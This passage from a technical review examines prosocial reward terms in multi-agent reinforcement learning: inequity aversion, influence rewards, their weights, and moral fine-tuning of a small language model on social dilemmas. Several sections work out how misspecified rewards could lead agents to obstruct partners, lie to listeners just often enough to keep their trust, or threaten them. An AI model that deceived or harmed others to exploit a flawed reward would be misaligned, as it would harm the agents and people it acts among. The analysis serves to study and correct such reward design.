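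When two learning agents played this one-choice game, making one of them prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent's own payoff also rose, so even a designer who cares only about that agent may want to make it care about its partner.

Results varied more in games of many steps. Making one agent prosocial helped in a game about waiting for plants to ripen, because once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. It brought little benefit in a grid-world stag hunt where the stag chases the nearest agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer explain that early in training the chased agent tends to run into the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag.

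The benefit also depends on how much one agent can influence the rest. When four agents each played the one-choice stag hunt only with a fifth, making the fifth prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In a weak-link game, where each of five players chooses an effort level and the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. A player that raises its effort above the lowest level lowers its own payoff without helping anyone, so an altruist has no more reason to do so than a selfish player.

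Peysakhovich and Lerer name two further drawbacks of adding others' payoffs to an agent's reward. If the agent has little influence on those payoffs, they mostly add noise, which slows learning. And if the partner cannot adapt, the agent earns more by playing selfishly.

### Selfish partners

In a social dilemma, a partner can exploit an altruist. For example, a prisoner's dilemma might give each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and when only one player defects, give the defector 4 and the cooperator 0. An agent rewarded with its own payoff plus w times its partner's should cooperate with a cooperator if 3 + 3w > 4, and with a defector if 4w > 1 + w. Both conditions reduce to w > 1/3. Above this value, the agent maximizes its reward in each round by cooperating, whatever its partner does, and below it by defecting.

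A selfish partner that learns alongside such an agent will learn to defect, because defecting earns it 4 and cooperating earns it 3. The pair then gets a total of 4, all of which goes to the partner, compared with 6 if both had cooperated. The term has worked as written, because the partner is better off than under mutual defection, but it has also removed the partner's reason to cooperate. For these cases, Peysakhovich and Lerer point to strategies that cooperate only if the partner does.

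### Language models trained on the sum of payoffs

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied a weighted-sum reward to a language model. The researchers used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from 2024, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The prompt contained the payoff table, with neutral labels for the two actions, and both players' previous moves. The model's utilitarian reward was the sum of the two players' payoffs. Against an opponent that copied the model's last move, it learned to cooperate, which earns the highest total in that game.

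They then tested the model on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games, with new labels and an opponent that moved at random. It cooperated almost every time, regardless of the opponent's last move or the payoffs. This is a serious mistake in one of the games, Iterated Defective Coordination, where each player gets 4 if both choose the action labelled as defection, 1 if both choose the one labelled as cooperation, and 0 if their choices differ. Against an opponent that picks each action half the time, the two players' combined payoff averages 4 per round if the model always defects and 1 if it always cooperates.

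The formula gives the higher reward for defecting in that game, so the fault lies in training. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always raises the total, so a model that has learned "increase the sum" and one that has learned "choose cooperation" behave identically. Tennant and colleagues suggest that their model learned a bias towards cooperation, or that it could not take the opponent's last move into account. Their further tests suggest that each model learned something even narrower, which was to choose its usual label. When the team swapped the meanings of the original labels, the model trained on selfish rewards appeared moral and the morally trained ones did worse. Reversing the order of both rows and columns in the payoff table had a similar effect.

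They also trained a model on a rule instead of a sum, with a penalty of 3 for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated. In the tests, this model almost never broke the rule, but it mostly defected after the opponent had defected, which would make it harder to exploit than the utilitarian model. The rule also needs no access to the opponent's payoffs, but it gives the model no reason to choose whichever outcome is best for both players.

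*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier work in which moral training encouraged models to cooperate but may also have made them easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

*MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about written moral dilemmas according to a chosen ethical framework. On dilemmas unlike those in training, utilitarian training raised the score for agreement with utilitarian choices from about 0.21 to 0.96. The score measures only whether a choice fits the framework, not how the choice affects other players or how the model would fare against a selfish opponent.

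*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on example choices instead of training it with a reward. The examples were the best choices, computed for a self-interested agent and for a morally motivated one, in a prisoner's dilemma where players move in turn. With this method, a designer can check which choices maximize a utility function before training a model on them. The best choices also depend on what the agent expects others to do, which the paper fixed in advance. A moral agent that expects its partner to cooperate would need different examples if the partner then defects.

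## Influence rewards that change partners without helping them

An influence reward gives an agent a bonus for changing what its partners do, whether or not the change helps them. Jaques and colleagues proposed it partly because it needs no access to other agents' rewards. They also expected that agents whose actions depended on one another would learn to coordinate.

### The formula, step by step

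Call the agent that earns the bonus the influencer. At each moment of the game, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the probabilities of the partner's possible actions, given what the partner sees and what the influencer has just done.
2. Work out the same probabilities for every action the influencer might have taken.
3. Average these sets of probabilities, weighting each by how likely the influencer was to take that action. The result describes how the partner would act if it knew nothing of the influencer's choice.
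4. Measure how far the probabilities from step 1 are from this average.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

influence = Σ p(b | a) × ln [p(b | a) / p(b)]

Here a is the influencer's action, and the sum runs over the partner's possible actions b. The term p(b | a) is the probability from step 1, and p(b) is the average from step 3. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the influencer has several partners, its total influence is the sum of its influence on each.

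Over many steps, the influencer earns the average of this quantity across its own actions. Because p(a) × p(b | a) is the joint probability p(a, b), the average can be rewritten:

Σ p(a) Σ p(b | a) ln [p(b | a) / p(b)] = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The right-hand side is the definition of mutual information, which measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's and is zero when the actions are independent. Jaques and colleagues add that whether a trained policy maximises mutual information depends on how learning goes. They use the divergence for each action as the reward because it credits the specific action that had the effect. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show which agent influenced which.

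### A guide and an obstructer

The formula puts numbers on the earlier example of a partner at a fork. Suppose there is food down one path, on the left or the right equally often, but only the influencer can see where. The influencer has two actions. After one of them, the partner goes left with probability 0.9, and after the other, it goes right with probability 0.9. The influencer takes each action half the time, so the partner's average behaviour is 50/50. Either action then earns

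0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

A guide uses the two actions to point at the path with the food, while an obstructer uses them to block that path so that the partner takes the empty one.

| Influencer | Influence reward | Partner's chance of food |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guide | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| Obstructer | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| Perfect guide | 0.69 | 1 |
| Perfect obstructer | 0.69 | 0 |

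The maximum of 0.69 is ln 2, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. No influencer can score higher when its partner has only two options, each equally likely on average.

The term gives the same reward for guiding a partner as for obstructing it, so the agent's own payoff decides between them. When food is scarce, that payoff may favour obstruction. Suppose the influencer eats whatever its partner misses, each meal is worth 1, and blocking reduces the influencer's reward by 0.5. Without an influence reward, a selfish agent leaves its partner alone, because that earns 0.5 on average, while blocking earns 0.9 in food but only 0.4 after the deduction. With an influence reward at a weight of 1, blocking earns 0.77, while guiding earns only 0.47 even with no deduction. The agent now does best by harming a partner it would otherwise have left alone.

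The formula also discourages reliable help. If the food is always on the left and the guide always points left, the partner's average behaviour is the same as its behaviour after the signal, so the influence reward is zero. The guide would earn more if it sometimes pointed the wrong way. Its signals earn a steady bonus only when they vary with something the partner can't see.

### Three experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

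Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the reward, each with five agents and five random seeds. The first version measured influence through ordinary actions. Some agents were influencers, and they moved first so that the others could respond within the same step. The calculation used the partners' actual policies, which is possible only if one program trains all the agents. The researchers compared this version with ordinary learners and with agents that could see one another's actions, even those of agents outside their view, but got no influence reward. Seeing others' actions helped somewhat, and adding the reward eventually led to significantly higher collective returns in both games.

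To find out why, they watched recordings of high-scoring groups. In one Cleanup group, the only influencer moved when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the other agents wandered about as they waited for apples to grow. Its movements therefore worked as a signal. When it set off towards an apple that another agent could not see, the other agent's action probabilities changed and the influencer earned its bonus. When it stood still, an agent cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown yet. This trained agent behaved like the guide in the fork example, but a case study of one group doesn't show how common such signals were.

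In a smaller test, called Box Trapped, one agent was shut in a box and another could either let it out or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Ordinary learners never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and the influence reward rose sharply when they did. But opening the box was the only way the influencer could change its partner's behaviour much, and it happened to help the partner. Jaques and colleagues did not test the reverse case, but in principle an influencer that could shut a free partner in the box should also earn a bonus for doing so.

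In the second experiment, each agent also sent one symbol per step from a small set, and all the others received it on the next step. The influence reward trained the part of the network that chose symbols, while extrinsic reward alone trained the part that chose actions. In the comparison group, extrinsic reward trained both parts. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and had higher returns for most of training. Their symbols also matched their own actions more consistently. Listeners responded to the symbols only occasionally, and an agent's influence was above its own average on fewer than 10% of steps.

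In the third experiment, agents no longer needed access to each other's policies. Each agent instead learned to predict the others' next actions from what it saw, and used these predictions to estimate its own influence. Since predictions about distant agents are unreliable, an agent earned the bonus only for partners within its view. Jaques and colleagues note that this may encourage agents to stay close to one another.

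| Agents | Final return, Cleanup | Final return, Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than ordinary learners in both games. The first two beat inequity aversion only in Harvest, and the third only in Cleanup.

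High collective returns don't rule out harm to individual agents. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents on the group's combined reward in Cleanup, no group scored above 20 without leaving at least one member with nothing. To check for this in the influence agents, they multiplied each group's return by a measure of equality. The influence agents still scored higher, so they probably didn't succeed by shutting their partners out. They probably also made little use of the fining beam, which would have sharply lowered their collective return.

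Even so, Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way. They say that whether the reward leads to cooperation may depend on the environment, the task and the balance between extrinsic and influence reward.

### The argument that messages are safe

Jaques and colleagues argue that this warning does not apply to influence through messages, because a partner can ignore a symbol but not a blocked path. If the listener's actions are trained only on extrinsic reward, it will learn to respond to a symbol only when doing so brings it more reward, so a speaker must send useful information to influence it.

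As evidence, they compared influence and reward across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. Agents more influenced by others' messages tended to earn more extrinsic reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but doesn't establish it, because a run where learning went well could produce both responsive listeners and high rewards. Scrambling trained speakers' messages and measuring how much reward their listeners lose would give more direct evidence.

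The argument's first assumption is that listeners learn only from their own payoffs. This was true in the message experiment, but not in the first experiment, where the best setting for Cleanup also gave the influence reward to the agents being influenced. An agent that earns a bonus for being influenced has a reason to respond to worthless signals. An envious listener poses a different problem, because learning where a richer agent is standing would raise its total reward if it then fined that agent.

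Listeners need time to learn which messages to trust, and must keep updating their policies afterwards. Early in training, a listener's network may react to symbols that carry no information, earning the speaker an influence bonus. A listener whose policy is fixed after training with honest speakers has no defence against a new speaker that uses the same symbols to mislead it.

The third assumption is that deception doesn't pay. Jaques and colleagues say that a speaker gains nothing by lying to the same listeners repeatedly, since it would lose its influence over them, but that this may not hold for single encounters. Even in repeated encounters, however, a speaker can lie quite often. At the fork, suppose the speaker's message names the right path 60% of the time. A listener that has learned these odds should always follow the message, because ignoring it would lead to food only 50% of the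 time. The speaker then earns the full 0.69 nats, exactly as it would if it were always honest. If it also gets the food that the listener misses, its best policy is to tell the truth just often enough to keep the listener's trust. (A speaker that always lied would do no damage, since the listener would learn to do the opposite.)

The listener in this example is still slightly better off than without the speaker, but a threatened listener is not. Suppose a symbol in Harvest reliably means that the speaker will fine anyone who stays in the patch. The symbol is useful to a listener, which loses a few apples by leaving but 50 by staying. The listener leaves and the speaker earns influence, but the listener would have been better off without the speaker. The argument shows only that following the message is better than ignoring it, not that the speaker helps the listener.

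The influence reward also does not measure effects on third parties. A message that leads a listener to the last apples in a patch helps the listener but destroys the patch for everyone else. All these failures are deductions from the reward formula and the rules of the games. Jaques and colleagues' results neither show them nor rule them out.

### Evidence of disruption

A brief literature search found no published experiment in which agents trained on an influence reward learned to disrupt their partners. The closest example it found is a drawing in *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) of a team of predators chasing prey, where one predator cuts across another's route. This strongly influences the teammate but makes the capture less likely. The paper presents this as a motivating example, not as something its agents did.

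The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that influence rewards are safe. Researchers usually publish results from the settings that worked best, so they tend to leave out settings that produced disruptive agents. Jaques and colleagues also excluded any Harvest run in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because that makes it easier for the others to harvest sustainably. An agent that its partners had driven away from the apples might look the same, so this rule could have removed cases of harmful influence.

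Later experiments have mostly used games with a shared team reward, in which an agent that disrupts a teammate also lowers its own extrinsic reward. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced SCIC, which adds an agent's influence on its teammates' next states to the team reward. The bonus does not distinguish help from harm. When Yu and colleagues tested SCIC on six StarCraft battle maps, it won more often than a standard learner on five of them and slightly less often on the sixth. On three maps, their own method won 84.4% of battles on average with the safeguard removed, compared with 88.8% with the safeguard and 75.6% for a learner with no influence reward. In these games, then, rewarding influence does more good than harm even when the reward ignores whether the influence helps. The results are weak evidence about games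 like Harvest, where an agent can gain from a partner's failure.

Designers also use measures closely related to influence rewards to build opponents. In a 2018 design, a video-game adversary seeks control over the player's next state, so a high score is compatible with hostile intent.

### Tying influence to what the partner gains

Later methods are designed to make the influence reward positive for helpful influence and negative for harmful influence. They multiply the reward by a measure of benefit, or replace the change in behaviour with a change in expected payoff. Jaques and colleagues suggested something similar in 2018, a form of "empathy" in which an agent would simulate how its actions affect another agent's expected reward.

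In 2020, Wang and colleagues published two influence rewards for exploration, EITI and EDTI, of which only EDTI takes others' payoffs into account. According to *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025), EITI uses mutual information to measure how an agent's actions affect what happens to others, while EDTI measures the agent's long-term effect on others' expected returns. In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) compared both with Jaques and colleagues' reward on two tasks for a pair of agents, with ten runs each. In one task, the agents had to push a heavy box to a wall together, and in the other, both had to reach the same room.

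| Reward | Push-Box, mean score | Secret Room, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on actions (Jaques and colleagues) | 86.67 | 0.25 |
| EITI, unsigned | 75.09 | 0.46 |
| EDTI, based on others' returns | 135.84 | 0.34 |
| Fayad and Ibrahim's own | 146.66 | 0.68 |

Taking others' returns into account clearly helped in the box task, although scores varied widely between runs. In the room task, however, EITI did better than EDTI. Neither task tests whether the sign prevents harm, because both agents succeed or fail together.

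Fayad and Ibrahim use another definition of influence. Their influencer tries to reduce the gap between what a teammate currently expects to earn and an updated target, which is the reward the teammate just received plus the value it expects from its next situation. They interpret a small gap as a sign that teammates are reaching their goals. In theory, however, the gap is also zero for a teammate that earns nothing and expects nothing, so an influencer could score well on this term by keeping a teammate somewhere uneventful. Fayad and Ibrahim do not report this perverse optimum in their experiments.

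#### Filtering influence by the team's results

Li, Tang and colleagues published a method called PMIC in 2022. According to Yu and colleagues, its training increases the mutual information between agents in high-return episodes and decreases it in low-return ones. They object that feedback on whole episodes is too coarse to show whether a particular action deserved encouragement. In their StarCraft tests, PMIC won 69.4% of battles on average, compared with 73.3% for a standard learner.

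At each step, their own method uses a learned model of the game to predict where each teammate will be over the next few steps, first after the action the agent took and then after alternatives to it. The average difference between these predicted positions is the agent's influence score. The method then multiplies the score by a gate between 0 and 1, which is higher when the latest step improved the team's prospects more than usual. The final return in the predator task was 57.6 with the gate and 47.3 without it.

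The gate reduces the bonus for harmful influence but never makes it negative. Yu and colleagues use an S-shaped function that gives about 0.73 for a step one standard deviation better than average and 0.27 for a step one standard deviation worse. An action with three times the ordinary influence score can thus get a larger bonus in the bad step (0.81) than an ordinary action gets in the good one (0.73), unless the cap on scores prevents it. The team reward still counts against the bad step, so whether the agent gains overall depends on the bonus's weight. All agents also share one gate, so if two teammates make good progress while a third blocks a fourth, the third agent's influence counts as beneficial.

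#### Multiplying by the partner's reward

Kölle and colleagues combine three terms in one reward: influence on the partner's actions, the same influence multiplied by the partner's reward, and the change in the partner's expected return. The partner's reward can include a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, because they aim to improve exploration. In a game they designed for this purpose, agents with the combined reward did better than agents without it. But reaching an unfamiliar situation doesn't necessarily benefit the partner, so an agent could earn the bonus by luring its partner into unexplored territory with nothing to eat.

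Whether the second term has the right sign depends on how the designer measures influence. KL divergence is never negative, so even an obstructer earns reward when its partner finds food. Kölle and colleagues also allow influence to be measured by the logarithm of p(b | a)/p(b) for the single action the partner took. This is negative when the influencer has made that action less likely, so an obstructer loses reward when its partner finds food despite the obstruction.

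The third term can fail to reward useful messages because it compares the partner's expected return after the actual message with the average over other possible messages. At the fork, an honest "left" and an honest "right" are equally valuable to the listener, so the difference is zero and a perfect guide earns nothing. A speaker gains only when its message raises the listener's expected return more than the alternatives would have on average, so the term rewards good news whether or not it is useful. In this example, including silence among the alternatives would let the term reward useful news.

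#### Signed influence

The most direct solution is in *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026), which trains cars to merge onto a motorway. It also uses the logarithm of p(b | a)/p(b), and multiplies it by how much better the other car's action was for the team than its average action. An agent earns a positive reward for making a good action more likely or a bad one less likely, and a negative reward for the reverse. *CARGO* calculates p(b) by giving equal weight to every action the agent could have taken, however rarely it takes them, so an agent that always helps can still have influence.

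The table applies these formulas to the guide and the obstructer at the fork, where food is worth 1 and counts as the team's gain. An agent that leaves its partner alone scores zero on all four.

| Reward | Guide | Obstructer |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (Jaques and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| KL divergence × partner's reward (Kölle and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Log ratio × partner's reward (Kölle and colleagues) | 0.53 | −0.16 |
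| Log ratio × gain over the partner's average action (Teng and colleagues) | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Only the last two make obstruction worse than doing nothing. The version by Teng and colleagues has a weakness of its own, because it calculates the partner's average action from the partner's policy after the influence has taken effect. If the obstructer makes its partner take the wrong path 99% of the time, that path is almost exactly the partner's average action, and the penalty shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.05. With complete control, the penalty disappears, and so does the reward for a perfect guide. Comparing the partner's action with what the partner would have done without the influence would avoid this.

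In dense traffic, the cars that Teng and colleagues trained completed the merge in 31% of episodes, compared with about 19% for the best competing method, and crashed less than half as often as the safest competing method. These figures don't show how much the signed influence reward contributed, because the method also includes a separate mechanism that rejects or corrects unsafe changes to the policy.

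## Setting the weights and testing the trained agents

Every term described so far contains at least one number that the designer has to choose, and changing that number alone can make the term useless, helpful or harmful. At a very low weight, the agent behaves as if the term were absent. At a higher weight, it gives up some of its own payoff to score better on the term, and the group gains if the way to do this with the least sacrifice also helps others. At an even higher weight, the agent can raise its total reward through wasteful or harmful acts that would not have raised it at lower weights.

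### The working range of the guilt weight

A single round of a public goods game without fines shows where these ranges begin and end. Each token a player invests in the common project pays every player, including the investor, an amount a, which is below 1. A selfish player would lose 1 − a on each token it invested, so it invests nothing, although the group gains from each invested token whenever a times the number of players is above 1.

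Suppose that one player has the Fehr–Schmidt guilt penalty with weight β. Investing a token lowers its own payoff by 1 − a and raises everyone else's by a, so its lead over each of them shrinks by 1. If it is ahead of all the others, its guilt penalty falls by β. Investing therefore raises its total reward only if

β > 1 − a

A player has the most incentive to contribute when it is ahead of everyone, because contributing while behind some of the others relieves less guilt and may add to its envy. If β is below 1 − a, the player never contributes, whatever the others do.

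In the game that Herrmann and colleagues used, a is 0.4, so β must exceed 0.6. If the other three players invest all 20 of their tokens, a player that invests nothing ends up with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each. At β = 0.5, investing nothing gives that player a utility of 44 − 0.5 × 20 = 34, and investing everything gives it 32, so it keeps its tokens, as it would without the guilt term. At β = 0.7, investing nothing gives it only 30, so it invests everything.

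The range ends at β = 1, above which a leading agent gains by burning its own payoff. This problem would not show up in the public goods game. Burning a token and investing one both reduce the agent's lead over each other player by 1, but investing also returns an amount *a* to the agent. An agent with β = 1.2 would therefore invest as long as it could, and would burn tokens only in a game where it had nothing to invest in.

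Even a β inside the range may not be enough if some players never invest. Let s be the share of the others who invest nothing, and suppose that the rest invest as much as the guilty player does. By keeping back one token, the guilty player saves 1 − a, moves ahead of the investors and closes some of its gap to the free riders. It goes on investing only if

β(1 − s) > 1 − a + αs

With a = 0.4, no envy and one free rider among the three others, β must be above 0.9 for an agent to contribute. With two free riders, it would have to be above 1.8, well past the point where an agent gains by burning reward. Envy raises the threshold further, and with one free rider an α of 0.2 brings it to 1. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

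### How smoothing changes the weight

Smoothing increases the penalty for a payoff gap by a factor that depends on γ and λ. As long as the same agent stays ahead and the episode continues, the factor is

1 + γ²λ + (γ²λ)² + … = 1/(1 − γ²λ)

One γ comes from the decay of the smoothed rewards and the other from the discounting of later penalties. The weight times this factor is equivalent to the weight alone in a one-shot game. With the values that Demir and colleagues used, the factor is the 8.5 from earlier. A slower decay makes it much larger. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used smoothed rewards that keep 0.975 of their value on each step and a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the factor about 29.

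The table applies this to a public goods game with a = 0.4 that is played at every step. The smoothed rows use γ = 0.99. The last column shows the effect of a guilt weight of 0.05.

| Share of smoothed reward kept per step | Factor | Contributing pays above | Burning pays above | Effect of β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 1 | β = 0.6 | β = 1 | None |
| 0.891 (Demir and colleagues) | 8.5 | β = 0.071 | β = 0.118 | None |
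| 0.94 (illustration) | 14.4 | β = 0.042 | β = 0.069 | Agent contributes |
| 0.975 (Wang and colleagues) | 28.8 | β = 0.021 | β = 0.035 | Agent contributes, or burns if it can't |

Hughes and colleagues found that a weight of 0.05 worked best, but they give no value for the decay λ. Someone who copies their weight and guesses λ could get the result in any of the three smoothed rows. The thresholds for Cleanup will also depend on λ, but they will differ because the return on cleaning depends on the state of the river.

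For envy, an α of 5 corresponds to a one-shot weight of about 42 with the faster decay and 144 with the slower one. The highest value that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for people was 4. Changing the discount factor, even for unrelated reasons, also changes the multiplier that converts α to a one-shot weight. If λ is 0.985, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 roughly doubles this multiplier, from 29 to 59. Papers would be easier to compare if they reported the product of the weight and the multiplier, or at least γ and λ along with the weight.

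### How the founding experiments set their weights

Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values for α and β and reported the pair with the strongest results, but they did not report the returns at the other values. They also call the mix of agents in the group an additional hyperparameter, a setting that the designer fixes before training. A designer who adopts their method must therefore choose two weights, a decay rate and the number of agents that get each weight.

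McKee and colleagues chose weights of 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup based on the collective return of populations of 20 altruistic agents. They then used the same weights for every other target. Their plot of the weight search marks the populations in which some agents had a zero or negative return, but the choice of weights depended only on the collective return.

The same weight has a different effect at 45°. An altruistic agent always moves closer to its target when the others gain, but a 45° agent that is level with the others moves away from its target if it cleans the river while they eat. A higher weight therefore keeps the 45° agent closer to equality without making it more helpful. Testing a range of weights at 45° could show why these populations earned almost nothing in Cleanup. If returns rose at some higher weight, the original weight was too low, but if they stayed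 near zero at every weight, the formula itself would more likely be the cause.

Jaques and colleagues trained agents with many randomly chosen settings, using five random seeds for each, and plotted the results for the best setting. They raised the weight on influence gradually during training, so the weights below are the final values.

| Version of the influence reward | Final weight, Cleanup | Final weight, Harvest |
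|---|---|---|
| Through actions | 0.146 | 0.224 |
| Through messages | 2.752 | 4.825 |
| Estimated by each agent | 0.620 | 2.521 |

The largest weight is 33 times the smallest, although the idea behind the reward term is the same. The best settings also differed in the number of influencers, the measure of divergence and whether the influenced agents received a bonus. None of these numbers can serve as a default for a new game.

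In Cleanup, the best extrinsic weight for messages was zero, so the reward for messages ignored any reduction in the speaker's own payoff from a harmful message. With this weight, any perverse optimum of the prosocial term is also an optimum of the total reward, and the only protection is that listeners may learn to ignore the speaker.

### What the best setting hides

Reporting only the best weight leaves out how the reward term behaves at other weights. The best weight might be in the middle of a wide range of good values or next to a value at which agents attack each other. A designer adapting the term to another game needs to know which is the case.

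The best result is also likely to be partly luck. Suppose a term has no effect, single runs vary with a standard deviation of 100, and a designer tries 20 settings with five runs each. The five-run averages will vary with a standard deviation of about 45, and the best of the 20 will be about 80 above the true mean. Searching equally hard for the best ordinary learner removes much of this advantage, but a prosocial agent has more settings to search over. Rerunning the best setting with new seeds removes the bias.

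Jaques and colleagues ran a search of the same size for ordinary learners, over the settings that both kinds of agent shared. They also plotted the average of the five best settings, and agents with the influence reward still did better. A single lucky setting is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage, but the average covers only the best settings, so it doesn't show how the worst ones performed.

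Averages can also hide failures within a setting. In Cleanup, McKee and colleagues' 16 mixed populations with a mean target of 60° had an average return of 319, with a standard deviation of 335. Some populations must have done far better than others, so the average describes few of them well.

### Replications

There is little evidence from independent teams. Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo co-authored all four papers that introduced or tuned these terms between 2018 and 2020, which covered inequity aversion, influence, evolved rewards and social value orientation. Jaques et al. and Wang et al. compared their methods with the inequity-aversion scores published in 2018 and did not retrain inequity-averse agents.

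Heemskerk (2020), working outside that group, combined two intrinsic rewards in a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*. One reward was for curiosity and the other was for empowerment, which is an agent's control over what happens next. The influence reward is a social form of empowerment. Heemskerk trained several kinds of agent in Cleanup and Harvest, with and without intrinsic rewards, and found no conclusive evidence that the rewards changed the outcome. In Harvest, the training algorithm failed altogether.

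This result doesn't refute the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues and Jaques and colleagues used an algorithm called A3C, whereas Heemskerk used PPO and, as Heemskerk acknowledges in the thesis, did not tune its settings. The result does suggest that a prosocial term may not work with a different algorithm unless the designer searches again for good settings.

The 2026 experiments by Demir and colleagues and by Mohamed and colleagues come closer to repeating the 2018 work on inequity aversion, although both groups changed the games. Both groups found that inequity aversion could leave agents idle or fighting.

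The experiments are now much faster to repeat. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) published fast versions of nine social dilemma games in *SocialJax*, including Clean Up, Coins and three forms of Commons Harvest, along with code for McKee and colleagues' reward. Training runs at least 50 times as fast as with the standard tools for Melting Pot 2.0, on a machine with 14 processors and one graphics card. They also plotted the payoffs of cooperators and defectors to check that the games are dilemmas. Leibo is again a co-author, but anyone can use the code. At this speed, a small team could test a term at eight weights, with ten seeds, in several versions of a game.

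### Letting evolution set the weights

Wang and colleagues (a different group from the Wang and colleagues who proposed EITI and EDTI) replaced the hand-set weights with a small neural network that turns the smoothed rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward. Within episodes, each agent learned a policy from its total reward. Over a much longer period, selection and small random changes adjusted the reward network's weights.

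The results depended heavily on what the selection rewarded. When each agent had its own reward network, selected by that agent's payoff, the networks evolved to be selfish. They brought no improvement in Cleanup and only a moderate one in Harvest. In another version, all five agents in an episode shared one reward network, selected by the group's return. These groups did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, even though players met at random. Individual reward networks also did very well when the researchers matched cooperative agents with one another, but that requires a reliable signal of who is cooperative.

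The evolved networks differed between the games. Each network added the outputs of two internal units, with a separate weight for each. In Cleanup, one weight ended up near zero, and Wang and colleagues think the agents only needed to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, which the researchers link to the need to prevent overharvesting. This difference supports their view that a designer can't expect to predict the right weights for every game.

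Opposite signs also mean that an evolved reward can fail the sign test. Take a made-up network in which S is the sum of the others' smoothed rewards and the intrinsic reward is

max(S, 0) − 2 × max(S − 10, 0)

While S is below 10, the agent gains 1 for every unit the others gain. Above 10, it loses 1 for every unit they gain, so it benefits from harming them. Such a reward might discourage overharvesting, but it would also give agents a reason to fine successful partners. Wang and colleagues do not report whether their Harvest networks had a region where the reward fell as others gained. The shared networks based on past rewards led to less fining than the individual ones, perhaps because every fine lowered the group return that determined which networks survived.

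With evolution, the designer must instead choose what to select for. A network selected for collective return can spread even if it leaves one member of each group with nothing. In Harvest, the shared networks based on past rewards produced very equal payoffs, but in Cleanup equality was generally lower and fluctuated during training. The method also assumes every agent knows every other agent's rewards exactly.

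### Adapting the values during training

A 2026 method adjusts the size of its rewards as agents learn. It builds on Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in which agents send each other small rewards called tokens. An agent sends a token when a step goes at least as well as it expected, and the recipient answers with a positive or negative token depending on how its own step went. In MATE, the designer sets the token size, and results in some games depend heavily on it.

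In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange*, Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026) replaced the fixed size with a measured one. On every step, each agent adds up how much better or worse than expected things went for itself and its neighbours, and compares this sum with the previous step's. If the agent has just earned a reward, it sends tokens equal to any rise in the sum, or receives a penalty of twice any fall.

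They tested this in a four-agent version of Coins, with five training runs per method. The group's total reward was 50% higher than with the standard token size of 1, and slightly higher than with a token size of 1.5 that they had tuned by hand. Without the penalty, the agents did not learn to cooperate. The researchers set the penalty's multiplier of 2 themselves, so the part of the method that cooperation depended on is still hand-tuned.

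The penalty also has a gap, because it applies only on steps when the agent has earned a positive reward. That suits Coins, where an agent harms another by taking a coin and earns a reward in the same step. An agent that pressed the button in Take apples would earn nothing on that step, so it would receive no penalty, however much its neighbour lost. Mizuno and colleagues did not test a game of this kind.

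### Which results to report

However the weights are set, testing should begin with a full sweep of weights, including zero, values on both sides of any threshold the designer has calculated, and at least one value that the designer's analysis predicts will be too high. If the agents still behave well at that value, the analysis is missing something.

The number of runs matters because harmful behaviour may appear in only some of them. If one run in ten goes wrong, the chance of seeing no bad run is 59% with five runs and 12% with 20. The report should include failed runs, because an agent that ends up with nothing is relevant to whether the term harms anyone. Jaques and colleagues, following earlier work, excluded such runs in Harvest.

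The next thing to report is each agent's payoff, because summary scores can mislead. Hughes and colleagues measure equality with a formula based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

equality = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2N × total payoff)

Suppose that two agents have payoffs of 10 and 2, and the poorer one destroys 8 of the other's.

| | Before: (10, 2) | After: (2, 2) |
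|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.67 | 1 |
| Total payoff | 12 | 4 |
| Total × equality | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest payoff | 2 | 2 |

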